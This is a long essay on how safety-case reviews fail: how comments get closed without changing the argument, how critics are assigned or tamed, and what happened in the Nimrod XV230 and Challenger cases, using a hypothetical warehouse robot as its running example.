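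This is mildly encouraging for reviews, because assessing the author's replies honestly, instead of just ticking them off, could stop unearned confidence from building up. A reply about tyre standards would be a good one to assess this way, because it has so little bearing on grip on wet concrete. But the students had to be told that their arguments were poor, and an author whose replies are all marked "accepted" in the comment log is told the opposite.

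In experiments from 2004, Derek Rucker and Petty gave people a very compelling message and asked some of them to argue against it. Those who argued against it but were still persuaded became more certain of their new opinion than people who had changed their minds just as much after thinking about the message more neutrally. They had looked for good counterarguments and found none, and they took this as a sign that the message was strong.

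Someone who reviews a safety case is often in that position. The company asks an engineer to find fault with the case, the engineer cannot, and the engineer ends up supporting it more firmly than a colleague who only read it. That is reasonable after a week examining the robot and much less so after an afternoon reading a PDF, but the feeling of having tried and failed may be much the same. The experiments did not vary how well equipped people were to find a flaw, so they don't show whether people adjust their confidence enough for the difference.

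Some replies to an objection don't address it. Whoever wrote the robot's safety case could answer a question about wet floors by pointing to 1,000 successful stops and a good maintenance record. Psychologists call it bolstering when a person adds support for their original belief without addressing the opposing argument. *Resistance strategies and attitude certainty in persuasion* (Blankenship et al., 2023) compared bolstering with counterarguing in two experiments.

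The first involved 241 students who supported drug testing for people on welfare. They all read the same three arguments against it, labeled as either the strongest or the weakest available. They wrote down their thoughts, and a computer then gave everyone a fake score of 9 out of 10. Half the students were told the score measured how well their thoughts refuted the arguments, and the other half were told it measured how well their thoughts supported their own opinion.

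Among students who believed that they had refuted the message, certainty averaged 7.01 if the label said "strong" and 6.12 if it said "weak". Among those who believed that they had supported their own view, the label made no real difference, with averages of 6.53 and 6.66. The second experiment, with 287 students and a proposal that students should either work for their university or pay out-of-state tuition, produced the same pattern. The gap in the counterarguing groups was smaller this time, at 6.93 against 6.38. (The paper gives both gaps as 0.53 of a standard deviation, but the second experiment's own averages and spreads imply about 0.34.)

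Every group read a message, so it isn't clear whether refuting a strong message raised certainty or refuting a weak one lowered it. The results for bolstering are perhaps more relevant to safety cases. People who think they have backed up their own position seem to end up about equally sure whether the attack was strong or weak. An author who answers every comment by listing the system's merits could finish the review with confidence that has nothing to do with what the reviewers asked.

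Researchers disagree about how well bolstering a belief with supporting arguments protects it. In McGuire's 1961 experiment, supporting arguments alone gave no reliable protection. In *An Experimental Examination of Strategies for Resisting Persuasion*, Cameron, Jacks and O'Brien (2002) had people listen to a persuasive message and then copy out prepared statements. Copying bolstering statements built resistance, but copying counterarguments did not. Timing probably doesn't explain why the two studies differ, because McGuire's supporting arguments worked no better when students read them after the attack (an average of 10.42) than before it (10.54). Copying counterarguments may have failed partly because it is a weak form of arguing, though signing off a reply that a colleague drafted is not very different.

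### When the objection comes from an expert

Students in these experiments judged an attack partly by its label, and every real review is labelled as expert. In two later experiments, Tormala and Petty varied who had supposedly written the message. People who resisted the message became more certain of their own opinion only if its source had high expertise. This happened even when they weren't told to counterargue.

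Two further studies found that resisting a message raised certainty mainly in people who had thought hard about it, or who generally enjoy thinking hard. A conscientious approver who reads each exchange in the comment log and notices that the claim has withstood the objections is more like the people whose certainty rose, while a bored approver who skims the log may gain little confidence from it.

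These results suggest that rebutting a weak objection should do little for anyone's confidence if everybody can see that it is weak. When one of the five engineers asks how the author defines "touching", the site manager probably doesn't conclude that the robot has passed a severe test. The danger is greater when the weak objection comes from a prestigious expert. If a visiting professor of robotics asks when the distance sensor was last calibrated, and accepts the certificate the author produces, the manager may well assume that the professor asked the hardest question there was and that the claim has survived it. But the author would have had the same certificate even if the robot slid on wet concrete.

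This is an inference from studies of students' opinions, and nobody has tested it on people who approve safety cases. The effect may well be weaker for them, because the experts in the experiments argued for a conclusion that readers rejected, whereas a professor who asks about a sensor is not claiming that the robot is dangerous. It is also reasonable to give weight to expertise, since an expert who has examined a system properly is more likely than a layman to find a fault. The manager's mistake would be to assume that the professor had done such an examination.

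The students who believed that the arguments were weak gained no certainty, although they read the same words as everyone else. A cover note might therefore keep the manager's confidence near where it started if it said that the reviewers had one afternoon, saw only the document and did not consider floor conditions. It is less clear whether this would work on a manager under pressure to open the warehouse.

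### Assigned and sincere critics

Organizations that worry about too much agreement often appoint someone to disagree. The Catholic Church created the office of devil's advocate in 1587 to argue against candidates for sainthood. In a safety review, a manager might ask one engineer to attack the case whether or not that engineer doubts it.

Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist who studies dissent, compared assigned critics with sincere ones in two experiments published in 2001. Nemeth describes both in *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), an article in *Spirituality & Health*. In the first, people sat in groups of four, separated by partitions, and discussed by computer how much compensation an injured person should receive. They could choose among eight amounts, from under $75,000 to over $525,000, and everyone began below $150,000. The computer supplied the other members' messages. In some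 groups, all the others agreed with the participant. In other groups, one of them argued for a high award, either sincerely or because the experimenter had asked that person to play devil's advocate, with the same arguments in both cases.

Afterwards, participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter produced more thoughts of their own and considered both sides fairly evenly, while those who had faced a devil's advocate produced more thoughts supporting the position they already held. The devil's advocate should have made them doubt their view, but apparently prompted them to defend it.

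In the second experiment, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose real opinion the group didn't know, one known to disagree with the assigned position, and one known to believe it. Groups of four discussed a management problem for eight rounds, and participants then proposed as many solutions as they could. Participants produced more and better solutions with the sincere dissenter than with any of the advocates. Assigning the role removed the benefit even when the group knew that the advocate believed the position.

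Nemeth's explanation is that people respond differently to someone who is playing a part. Trying to change an actor's mind is pointless, and the actor shows none of the courage of someone who sincerely and persistently disagrees. Listeners can therefore treat the exchange as an exercise. Something similar may have happened to in-house dissenters in government whose objections everyone expected.

In these experiments, the sincere dissenter and the devil's advocate both followed a script, so they differed only in what participants believed about them. This is good experimental design because it separates the effect of sincerity from the effect of better arguments. In a real review, however, we would expect a sincere critic and an assigned one to look in different places and find different things. The experiments did not test which of them would be more likely to discover that a robot slides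 on wet floors. Nemeth and colleagues counted thoughts in one study and rated solutions in the other, but they did not measure certainty or test whether decisions were correct. The first study found more defensive thoughts with a devil's advocate than with a sincere dissenter, so we cannot conclude from it that a devil's advocate leaves people more entrenched than no critic would.

Other research is more favorable to devil's advocacy. Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of laboratory experiments found that it led to better decisions than relying on an expert's recommendation that nobody had criticized. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, gave 25 groups a complicated planning task and compared devil's advocacy with dialectical inquiry, in which the critic must also propose a rival plan. The devil's advocate groups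 developed better assumptions but took longer to finish. This result supports one form of assigned dissent over another but doesn't show that either is better than none.

These findings are compatible with Nemeth's, since an assigned critic can be much better than no critic and still worse than a sincere one. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, tested both kinds of dissent in one study. Escalation of commitment is the tendency to persist with a losing course of action or invest more in it, a familiar danger in late, expensive engineering projects. Groups of three made repeated decisions about how to divide money between two alternatives. In some groups, all the members had privately preferred the same option, and in others their preferences had differed. In half the groups of each kind, one member played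 devil's advocate.

Escalation fell in groups that had both real disagreement and a devil's advocate. One plausible explanation is that the role gave people permission to voice doubts that some of them already had. In a group whose members all agreed, the advocate had fewer doubts to bring out. This suggests that a safety review should choose reviewers with differing views before asking any of them to attack the case. Five engineers who all expect the robot to work may gain little from picking one of themselves at random to be the critic.

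Real disagreement helps even when nobody is right. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues gave 135 groups of three a problem in which each member had only some of the facts, and the best choice became clear only when they combined them. Groups whose members all began with the same wrong preference hardly ever found the answer. Groups whose members began with different preferences did significantly better, even if all of them were wrong, mainly because they discussed the problem more intensively. They did better still if one member began with the correct choice. Unlike the experiments on certainty, this one had a right answer, which makes it more useful for judging whether a review would find a fault.

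An assigned critic might become more sincere by doing more work. Interviewed by Schlitz in *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth describes an investment firm that chooses a stock and then requires someone to spend several days writing out why the decision is wrong, and to answer questions about it. Nemeth considers this about as close to real dissent as a group can get without a dissenter. This is expert opinion, not an experimental result, but it fits the idea that people who search seriously for a flaw may begin to believe there is one.

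### From students to approvers

Most of the participants in these experiments were students, and most of the topics were matters of opinion. The researchers could not say that a student had become too certain that a university should have a comprehensive exam, because there is no correct answer to check against. An approver's misplaced confidence can lead to someone being injured. That risk might make approvers more careful than students, but it might also make them more eager to hear that the system is safe, especially after the company has promised a delivery date.

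Approvers also differ from the students in their starting point. McGuire chose beliefs that almost nobody had heard questioned, and Tormala and Petty chose a proposal that students already opposed. An approver may open a safety case with no settled view, or with several conflicting ones, and greater certainty may affect such a person differently. In three experiments, *A new look at the consequences of attitude certainty* (2008) tested the idea that certainty amplifies whatever effect an attitude already tends to have, rather than always making the attitude more durable. If that is right, an approver who has become certain while holding mixed feelings about a robot would not necessarily be harder to persuade.

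The evidence varies a lot in strength. Many experiments support inoculation, including a preregistered replication. The finding that people gain certainty from resisting a supposedly strong argument comes mostly from one group of researchers, although Blankenship and colleagues reproduced the difference between labelling an argument strong and labelling it weak.

No published experiment appears to have used a safety case to test whether answered objections raise an approver's confidence, which fits with how little evaluation of any kind Rae and colleagues found. Such an experiment would not be hard to run. Researchers could give experienced approvers the same flawed safety case, with a log of trivial comments and replies attached to half the copies. They could vary whether the comments came from a professor or a trainee, and record who approved the robot. They could then tell the approvers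 about the wet floor and record who changed their mind.

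## How are review comments closed without changing the argument?

Several people usually handle a reviewer's comment before the approver hears of it. Someone logs it, someone rates its severity, the author responds, someone marks it closed, and someone summarizes it. The reviewer's objection can get lost at any of these steps without anyone breaking a rule. The approver may then see a log in which every doubt has an answer, while the safety case still makes the same claim on the same evidence.

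### What can happen to a comment

Suppose one of the five engineers does ask how anyone knows that the robot stops on wet floors. The person taking notes writes "Clarify floor conditions in section 3". The author adds a sentence to section 3 saying that all the tests took place on dry concrete. The new sentence is true, may be useful to a careful reader, and fully answers the comment as logged, but it doesn't show whether the robot stops on wet floors.

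The author can also reword the claim to say that the robot "stops before touching a person under normal floor conditions". If "normal" means dry, this makes people safer only if the company also keeps the robot off wet floors, for example by keeping it out of the loading bay when it rains, rather than letting it go everywhere it went before.

Severity ratings matter because many review procedures let only serious comments hold up approval. The engineer rates the wet-floor comment "major". The author replies that the floor is dry most of the day and that the robot has never hit anyone, and the rating drops to "minor". Challengers sometimes exaggerate, so a lower rating may be correct, but the change is suspicious if nobody learned anything new about the robot between the two ratings.

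Another common reply points to a different document. The author writes "see cleaning procedure", and the procedure tells staff to dry the floor after mopping. It doesn't mention robots or rain blowing into the loading bay, but a reviewer with forty comments to get through may not open it. Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at the University of York, described a similar problem in 2008, in which a diagram states that all identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated and refers the reader to the hazard log, where the argument is less straightforward. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, recommends Kelly's article and repeats the warning.

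The author may promise to deal with wet floors in the next issue of the safety case. This can be reasonable. Britain's Ministry of Defence (MOD) describes writing a safety case as iterative, starting with requirements at the concept stage and developing along with the design, so an early issue will always have gaps. But if the robot starts work under issue 1 and somebody marks the comment "closed" instead of "open until issue 2", a year later the comment won't be on any list of unfinished work, and the engineer who raised it may have changed jobs.

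If the author alone decides when a comment is closed, nobody has to ask the engineer who raised it whether the reply answered the question. Asking helps, though people may soften their objections when someone comes back to discuss them. The same possibility arises with Anthropic's follow-up on dissenting answers in a staff survey.

An approver who reads "all comments closed" in the summary cannot tell whether a comment was reworded or re-rated, or whether anyone opened the relevant document. It is not known how often each of these happens, because organizations rarely publish their comment logs and researchers have mostly studied safety cases in other ways.

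### Three comments on the robot

Here is a log of the kind a site manager might receive.

| Comment | Severity | Author's response | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page 4 has "breaking distance" for "braking distance" | Minor | Corrected | Closed |
| There are no tests on wet floors | Major, revised to minor | Tyres meet the industry standard; see data sheet. Wet floors to be considered in issue 2 | Closed |
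| The supplier ran all the tests | Minor | The supplier holds a quality-management certificate | Closed |

The last line of the review log is "3 of 3 closed", but the log doesn't record what changed in the safety case. One comment corrected a typo, and the other two changed nothing. The claim is still that the robot stops before touching a person, and the evidence is still 1,000 successful stops on a dry floor.

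The count also gives the spelling mistake the same weight as the wet floor. Haddon-Cave found the same problem in whole safety cases, which gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones and so hid the hazards that mattered.

A certificate is not enough to answer the comment about the supplier. The 1,000 stops are good evidence against a faulty brake only if the supplier counted every run. If its staff treated each failure as a set-up error and ran the stop again, they would still report 1,000 successes, perhaps sincerely, even if the brake were faulty. A useful reply would include a record of every run, including the abandoned ones, or a repeat of some of the tests with the warehouse company's own engineers watching.

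The most direct substantive answer to the wet-floor comment would be a test in the loading bay, on wet concrete, with the robot fully loaded and moving at top speed. Ten runs would be too few. If the robot slides on one wet run in twenty, the company would need 59 runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one slide. If the robot stopped without sliding on all 59, the author could add the results to the safety case and claim that it stops on dry concrete and on concrete wet with water, though the claim still wouldn't cover oil or ice.

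If the robot slid, the company could change the robot. Braking distance grows with the square of speed and shrinks as grip improves. On a floor with half the usual grip, the robot needs twice the distance to stop, but slowing it from 1.5 to 1 metre per second would make that distance slightly shorter than at full speed on a dry floor. The engineers would have to repeat the wet tests at the new speed, because the calculation assumes that the wet floor has half the usual grip.

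The company might do neither and ban the robot from wet areas instead, or the site manager could read that nobody has tested it there and sign to accept the risk. Each of these responses produces evidence a reader can check, such as a new test report, a speed limit, a barrier across the loading bay or a signature under a plainly stated doubt. The log entry might then read "open", but the manager would know more than they would from a log that reads "3 of 3 closed".

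### How the Nimrod safety case was made

On 2 September 2006, Royal Air Force Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Helmand Province in Afghanistan after refuelling in the air. Six minutes after the first fire warning, the pilot of another aircraft saw the Nimrod explode. All 14 people on board died. Fuel, most likely an overflow from the refuelling, had reached a duct carrying very hot air through a compartment low in the fuselage. The crew could not reach the fire, and the compartment had no automatic system to put it out.

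Charles Haddon-Cave published *The Nimrod Review* (2009) after a two-year inquiry into the loss of RAF Nimrod XV230. The design flaws dated from about 1969, when the manufacturer fitted the duct, about 1979, when its successor company attached a cooling system to it, and about 1989, when permanent equipment for air-to-air refuelling was added. In the executive summary, reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, Haddon-Cave describes the aircraft's safety case as the best opportunity to catch these flaws and concludes that a careful one would have prevented the loss.

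Work on the Nimrod safety case ran from 2001 to 2005 and cost £400,000, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. BAE Systems, the manufacturer's successor, carried out the first two phases. The MOD's Nimrod project team carried out the third, and the defence technology company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. The crews and engineers at RAF Kinloss, where the aircraft were based, took no part, and very few of them knew the safety case existed. Most of those who worked on it assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway", because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and treated the task as paperwork.

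When BAE Systems finished its share, 40 percent of the hazards were still "Open" and 30 percent were "Unclassified", with some hazards in both groups. Many had only a vague recommendation for further work. Hazard H73, a fire started by the hot-air duct, was both open and unclassified.

The hazard that probably killed the crew was already on the list, with a status showing that nobody had dealt with it. The approvers did not see this because, at handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the project team and QinetiQ the impression that it had completed the task and that they could sign it off. Haddon-Cave found that BAE Systems deliberately did not disclose how much it had left open. In the 2017 speech, he recalled that the sign-off took place "during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon".

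QinetiQ was there to catch this sort of problem. It sent someone who had not been properly briefed to the critical meeting, asked no intelligent questions, and later signed off BAE Systems' work without reading any of the reports. A reviewer who has not read a report cannot notice that two-fifths of the hazards in it are open. QinetiQ's challenge was almost purely ritual, because its detection rate for H73 must have been close to zero, yet by signing it told everyone else that an independent expert was satisfied. BAE Systems went beyond ritual, because Haddon-Cave found that it had deliberately kept silent about the open hazards.

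The project team did not read the reports carefully. It had put a relatively junior person in charge of managing the task, with too little supervision. After the sign-off, it assigned each outstanding hazard to a risk category. It rated H73 "Tolerable", on what Haddon-Cave considered a plainly inadequate and unrealistic basis. That rating closed the hazard on paper without any change to the duct.

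### Reassuring statements that nobody checked

*MASSC Issue 3*, a British military manual on safety cases for aircraft, lists errors in the Nimrod safety case. According to the safety case, a fire detection and suppression system protected the compartment, but the compartment had no such system. The safety case described the duct as in use only while the engines were starting, when in fact crews routinely used it throughout a flight to supply the cooling system. The safety case also relied on insulation around the hot pipes, but the insulation had gaps, was in poor condition in places, and was missing from some parts.

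The safety case also put the chance of a leak from a fuel coupling at once in a million flying hours. The fleet had about 30 such leaks a year in 1988, and by 2006 the operational aircraft had one a fortnight. It also did not identify the route the fuel probably took, although crews had already seen fuel escape from a valve during refuelling, run back along the outside of the fuselage and get in again through the joints.

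Any of these statements would look like a good reply in a comment log. "Mitigated by fire suppression system" is short, technical and relevant, and would settle a comment about fire unless somebody looked for the system. According to the manual, the false claim could have discouraged anyone from thinking harder about the fire hazard. A mechanic could have corrected most of these errors in an afternoon by inspecting the aircraft. The document was hard to consult because only one computer terminal, at a BAE Systems site, gave full access to it.

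Warnings also came from outside the safety case. In November 2004, while work on it continued, the duct attached to the cooling system ruptured on another Nimrod. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call". Six years earlier, an RAF review team had reported low staffing, declining experience and too much work for an ageing fleet. *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction*, a chapter of the Nimrod Review, quotes the notes of a meeting that dismissed these concerns as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment lacking substantive evidence and focus". This wording plays down the concerns by describing the people who raised them. Haddon-Cave heard many of the same concerns from staff at RAF Kinloss in 2008.

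The same chapter attributes part of the project team's carelessness to the pressure it was under. Its parent organization had to cut costs by 20 percent in five years, while the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan increased the demand for aircraft. The team's leader, George Baber, told the inquiry he felt "abandoned" after a reorganization removed a layer of senior oversight. Haddon-Cave accepted that such pressures partly explained the failures but did not think they excused them. According to a BBC report reposted in the forum thread *Nimrod crash in Afghanistan Tech/Info/Discussion*, Baber told the inquest that a mistake in the hazard assessment had kept the team from seeing the risk, and that they would not have passed the aircraft as safe to fly had they known what was learned later.

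Haddon-Cave judged the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish", marked by incompetence, complacency and cynicism, but recommended keeping safety cases. Haddon-Cave wanted the MOD to write them itself instead of paying manufacturers, make them much shorter, give the people who fly and maintain the aircraft a major role, and call them "Risk Cases".

### Objections to the Nimrod Review

*The validity of the Nimrod Review (2009)*, an unsigned page critical of the inquiry, disputes when the MOD's safety arrangements began to decline. Haddon-Cave traced the decline to a defence review of 1998. The page says the inquiry had evidence that the decline began with a policy of 1987, which took effect in January 1988, and left that evidence out of the report. The page also partly defends Baber, saying he should have inherited a safety case that his predecessors had kept up to date but had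 to commission one instead.

If that is right, the blame should fall on more people and go back further. It would not change what happened at the handover meetings, and the page contains no challenge to the account of the open hazards or QinetiQ's failure to read the reports. Aerossurance is broadly sympathetic to the inquiry but thinks it did not make a good case for the introduction of business principles as an organizational cause. That criticism also concerns why people were careless and does not affect the account of what they signed.

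Hindsight is a more general worry. After an accident, it is easy to say that a better safety case would have prevented it, and nobody can rerun 2001 to 2005 to check. The Nimrod inquiry is in a stronger position than most because hazard H73 was already in the file, so thinking of it took no unusual imagination. It is less certain that the MOD would have fixed the aircraft quickly once it understood the hazard, given tight budgets and the demand for flights.

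### Audits that check the paperwork

An audit of the review process could miss all this. An auditor who examined the robot company's log would find that each comment had a severity rating, a response and a status, and that the revised rating was properly recorded, so the log would pass the audit.

Haddon-Cave found that audits of military safety cases tended to look at process rather than substance, and traced the complaint to an earlier inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash. One witness there, a former railway inspector, Major Holden, said that audits "tended to chase paper trails" and did not check what was happening on the ground. Holden thought that some auditors lacked the skill to do more, and that others believed their job was only to confirm compliance with an already accepted safety case. They seldom asked whether the safety case was adequate.

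Food inspectors have made similar mistakes. London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance* compares the Nimrod with a butcher whose products caused an outbreak of illness. The butcher had a written hazard analysis, as food businesses must. It included false claims about hygiene awards and a promise to cool meat at a physically impossible speed, and it left out the handling of bought-in products, where the outbreak began. The visiting inspectors spotted none of this, although they could have disproved the cooling claim with a thermometer.

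Ben Hutchinson's finding that audits reassure people more than they detect problems fits these cases. In *How audits fail according to accident investigations*, Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae (2024) note that few researchers have studied how well safety audits perform, though organizations rely heavily on them. They ask what investigators mean by blaming an accident on poor auditing. The question is fair because investigators can say "the audit should have been better" after any accident, and the next auditor can't learn from that what to do differently.

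An auditor can check what the corrective actions change. Audits based on generic criteria rather than an organization's particular risks can produce actions that miss the real problem. An audit of the robot review might require a new column for the date of each response and a refresher course on filling in the form. The company could complete both actions within a month, and the audit report would then have its own line reading "all actions closed". Sorting the actions into those that change a document and those that change the robot, the floor or the way people work would take a few minutes and show how little the audit had changed.

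### Do safety cases invite this?

Nancy Leveson, a professor of system safety, argued in 2011 that safety cases invite confirmation bias, a worry that Bloomfield and Rushby also raise. On this view, the closure moves come naturally to a sincere author. The author already believes the robot is safe, so they read the comment about wet floors as pointing to a gap in the explanation and add a sentence about floor conditions to fill it.

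Haddon-Cave reached a similar conclusion, calling safety cases that argue for safety "self-fulfilling prophesies". The new name "Risk Case" was meant to counter this. John McDermid and Tim Kelly at York had suggested that the document should argue that "the risks are controlled" and point out where more work is needed. Someone writing a Risk Case would at least have an obvious place to record the wet floor, but the new name would not stop them from collecting only the evidence that the risks are controlled.

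Peter Wilkinson, an offshore safety specialist, reviewed Leveson's *The use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* in December 2011 and revised the review in 2014. Wilkinson accepted the point about confirmation bias, but thought the remedy was a regulator who rigorously challenges the safety case, and that Leveson had paid too little attention to that role. Britain and Australia put great emphasis on it in their offshore oil industries, where regulators also seemed to have higher status and better pay than their American counterparts.

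Wilkinson had spent ten years at Britain's offshore regulator after the Piper Alpha oil platform disaster of 1988, helped develop its safety case rules, and later designed much of Australia's system. At the time of the reply he was advising the US Chemical Safety Board on its Deepwater Horizon investigation. He had a great deal of relevant experience, but there is also reason to expect him to favour regimes he had helped build.

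Leveson wrote that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson found no source for this and replied that published North Sea data did not support it, though those data began only in the late 1990s, several years after the safety case rules came in. Both agreed that rigorous studies were scarce. Major accidents are rare, many other things affect them, and nobody can count the disasters that a safety case prevented.

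Wilkinson also objected that Leveson relied too heavily on the Nimrod, which he regarded as a seriously flawed version of the safety case model. The objection has some merit, because QinetiQ was advising the MOD's own project team, and Britain had no independent regulator for military aircraft until the Military Aviation Authority began work in 2010. An offshore operator, by contrast, has to satisfy an outside body that can refuse the safety case. But the railways, a civilian industry with its own inspectors, drew complaints at the Ladbroke Grove inquiry that documents were written mainly for compliance and that audits never checked whether they were adequate. A regulator probably helps, but it can also read a log passively.

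Wilkinson's best evidence for safety cases is a 2003 literature review by the consultancy Vectra. It found good support for the view that Britain's rules had improved how companies identify and control hazards. Some organizations had never thought about their operations in such a structured way until they wrote a safety case. Views on whether writing one improved safety culture were more mixed. The review dealt with perceived benefits, and the clearest of them comes from writing the document, before any reviewer comments on it.

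## How do challengers come to go along or give up?

An engineer who asks about wet floors and gets a tyre data sheet in reply can press the point or let it go. Over several reviews, some challengers start going along with the author, often while still raising objections that no longer worry anybody. Others give up because they are tired or expect nothing to change. The approver may see the same short list of closed comments in both cases. The evidence on going along comes mostly from history and insiders' recollections, while the evidence on giving up comes mostly from surveys and interviews with employees.

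### Needing the author's goodwill

Suppose the robot company and its competitors hire consultants to challenge their safety cases. A consultant who delays an approval may lose the next contract. This can weaken reviews even if every consultant reports honestly. If strict consultants start with 50 of every 100 clients and lose half their remaining clients to lenient consultants each year, they will have about 6 left after three years, and most safety cases will get a lenient review.

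A challenger on the company's staff may depend on the safety case's author for a promotion or a reference. Dekker and Nyce (2013), in *There is safety in power, or power in safety*, point out that hospitals train junior surgeons to question the same senior surgeons whose letters of recommendation they need. Dekker and Nyce think it naïve to expect communication training to change that relationship.

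Outside reviewers also need test logs, documents and people willing to explain them, and the author usually controls all of these. The author may also control what reviewers publish. Anthropic, for example, had a veto over publication of reviews by METR, an AI evaluation group. Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 employees from a range of industries for *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*. One of them, a research engineer, depended on a partner in the firm for access to a lot of information, and kept quiet partly because he did not want to risk offending the partner. Of the 40, 34 had at some time felt unable to raise an issue they considered important. Thirty percent mentioned fear of a label such as "troublemaker", and 27.5 percent mentioned fear of damaging a relationship.

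Milliken and colleagues speculate that coworkers may stop trusting a person with such a label and leave them out of discussions, and that without cooperation the person does the job less well. A reviewer whom people avoid will probably find fewer faults next time. Even a reviewer who cares only about safety therefore has a reason to let a small point go, and can easily use the same reason later to let a larger one go.

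### Domesticated dissenters

James Thomson was an East Asia specialist at the State Department and the White House from 1961 to 1966, while the United States was going deeper into the Vietnam War. He saw officials stay silent or give way on one issue so that they would still have influence on later ones. They stayed in their jobs for the same reason. *How Could Vietnam Happen?* (Thomson, 1968) calls this the "effectiveness" trap.

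Some officials did object, and Thomson thought the administration tamed them by making them feel at home. He called this the domestication of dissenters. It satisfied the dissenter's wish to remain part of the group and the others' wish for a clear conscience. When George Ball, the second-ranking official at the State Department, began to express doubts, colleagues encouraged him to become the in-house devil's advocate on Vietnam and asked him to speak from time to time. Thomson assumed that Ball felt he had fought for what was right. The others felt they had given his side a full hearing, and the escalation continued. President Johnson is said to have greeted another doubter, Bill Moyers, as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". Thomson's own superior called him his "favorite dove", and Thomson admitted he had enjoyed the sense of acceptance.

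Thomson and a colleague who shared his doubts also spent much of their time answering critics of the war, because their superiors thought doubters were best at calming other doubters. Thomson even had to prepare a White House pamphlet entitled *Why Vietnam*. He fought unsuccessfully to put a question mark after the title. In a safety review, the equivalent would be having the engineer who worries about wet floors draft the company's reply to a worried trade union.

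A fixed role also makes an objection less informative. If everyone knows that Ball will oppose every escalation, his opposition to a particular plan does not help them tell a bad plan from a less bad one. They would have to listen to his reasons, and they can use his role as an excuse not to. Nemeth's experiments with devil's advocates are consistent with this.

Ball disliked this account of himself. In his 1982 memoirs, he wrote that Johnson had used the label "devil's advocate" to hide a real disagreement from outsiders, and he resented writers who treated his long effort to get the country out of Vietnam as a stylized exercise. The political scientists Leslie Gelb and Richard Betts also questioned how much the taming of dissenters explains. In *The Irony of Vietnam: The System Worked* (1979), the basis of an essay by Betts (1983), they argued that presidents heard a wide range of views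 and had few illusions about their chances, but escalated because they thought that losing Vietnam would be worse.

If Gelb and Betts are right, Ball's objections failed because Johnson understood them and chose to go on, and a sterner critic would probably have failed too. An approver who signs after reading that nobody has tested the robot on wet floors has knowingly taken a risk, whereas one who feels reassured just because the usual critic has spoken has only gone through a ritual. Thomson's essay is good evidence of how the meetings felt to a doubter, but he could not know what the president was thinking.

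### The night before the *Challenger* launch

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven crew members. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of its booster rockets. Morton Thiokol, a company with a plant in Utah, made the boosters for NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident questioned most of the main participants, so we can follow the argument almost hour by hour in their testimony.

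On the afternoon before the launch, Thiokol's engineers learned that the temperature at launch would be about 26°F (−3°C). The coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been at 53°F (12°C), in January 1985. On that flight, hot gas had blown past the first of the two O-rings in some joints and left jet-black soot. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer who had inspected the parts, feared that colder, stiffer rubber would seal too slowly. He compared it to plugging a crack with a brick instead of a sponge.

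A teleconference between Utah, Alabama and the launch site in Florida began at 8:45 p.m. Eastern time. Someone asked Boisjoly to put numbers on his concern, and he could not. He said he had been trying since October to get data on the rubber's resilience. Someone else pointed out that soot had also appeared after a launch at 75°F (24°C). Boisjoly answered that there had been much more after the cold launch. Bob Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, then presented the company's recommendation not to launch below 53°F.

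Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for Marshall, rejected the reasoning. At some point that night he complained that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, and that under it the shuttle might not fly until April. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was "appalled" but would not launch against the contractor's advice.

At about 10:30, Thiokol asked for five minutes off the line and took thirty. Jerry Mason, the senior manager in Utah, said they had to make a management decision. Arnold Thompson, another engineer, walked up to the managers and sketched the joint again. Boisjoly showed them the photographs of the soot. Each stopped when he saw that he was not persuading them. Mason then asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and four managers, including Lund, made the final decision without the engineers.

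The managers relied on existing tests, which suggested that an O-ring could lose three times as much material as in the worst case so far and still seal. They also expected the second O-ring to hold if the first did not. At about 11 p.m., Thiokol told NASA that the evidence on temperature was inconclusive and that it now recommended launching. Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's superior, asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody on the line spoke.

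The boosters, the forecast and the launch time had not changed since 8:45. Early the next morning, Mulloy and Reinartz told the director of Marshall that people had raised a concern and resolved it. The launch director and the two most senior shuttle managers never heard about it.

Lund tried to explain in his testimony why he had changed his mind. Thiokol normally had to convince Marshall that the boosters were ready to fly, but that night, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready". He noticed the reversal only days later. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that nobody could have proved that the seals would fail, because five of them held even on the flight that killed the crew. The engineers were right about the danger, but evidence of a danger cannot prove that an accident will happen. If the warehouse robot slides on one wet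 run in twenty, an engineer who has to prove that it will hit somebody on Tuesday will lose the argument, because it probably won't.

### Customer pressure or ordinary rules?

The Commission concluded that the decision-making was flawed. It found that managers at Marshall tended to keep serious problems to themselves instead of passing them upwards, and that Thiokol's management reversed its position against its engineers' views "in order to accommodate a major customer". Thiokol depended on that customer as a consultant depends on a client. Mason denied accommodating the customer, saying that Marshall's remarks had made little difference to his thinking.

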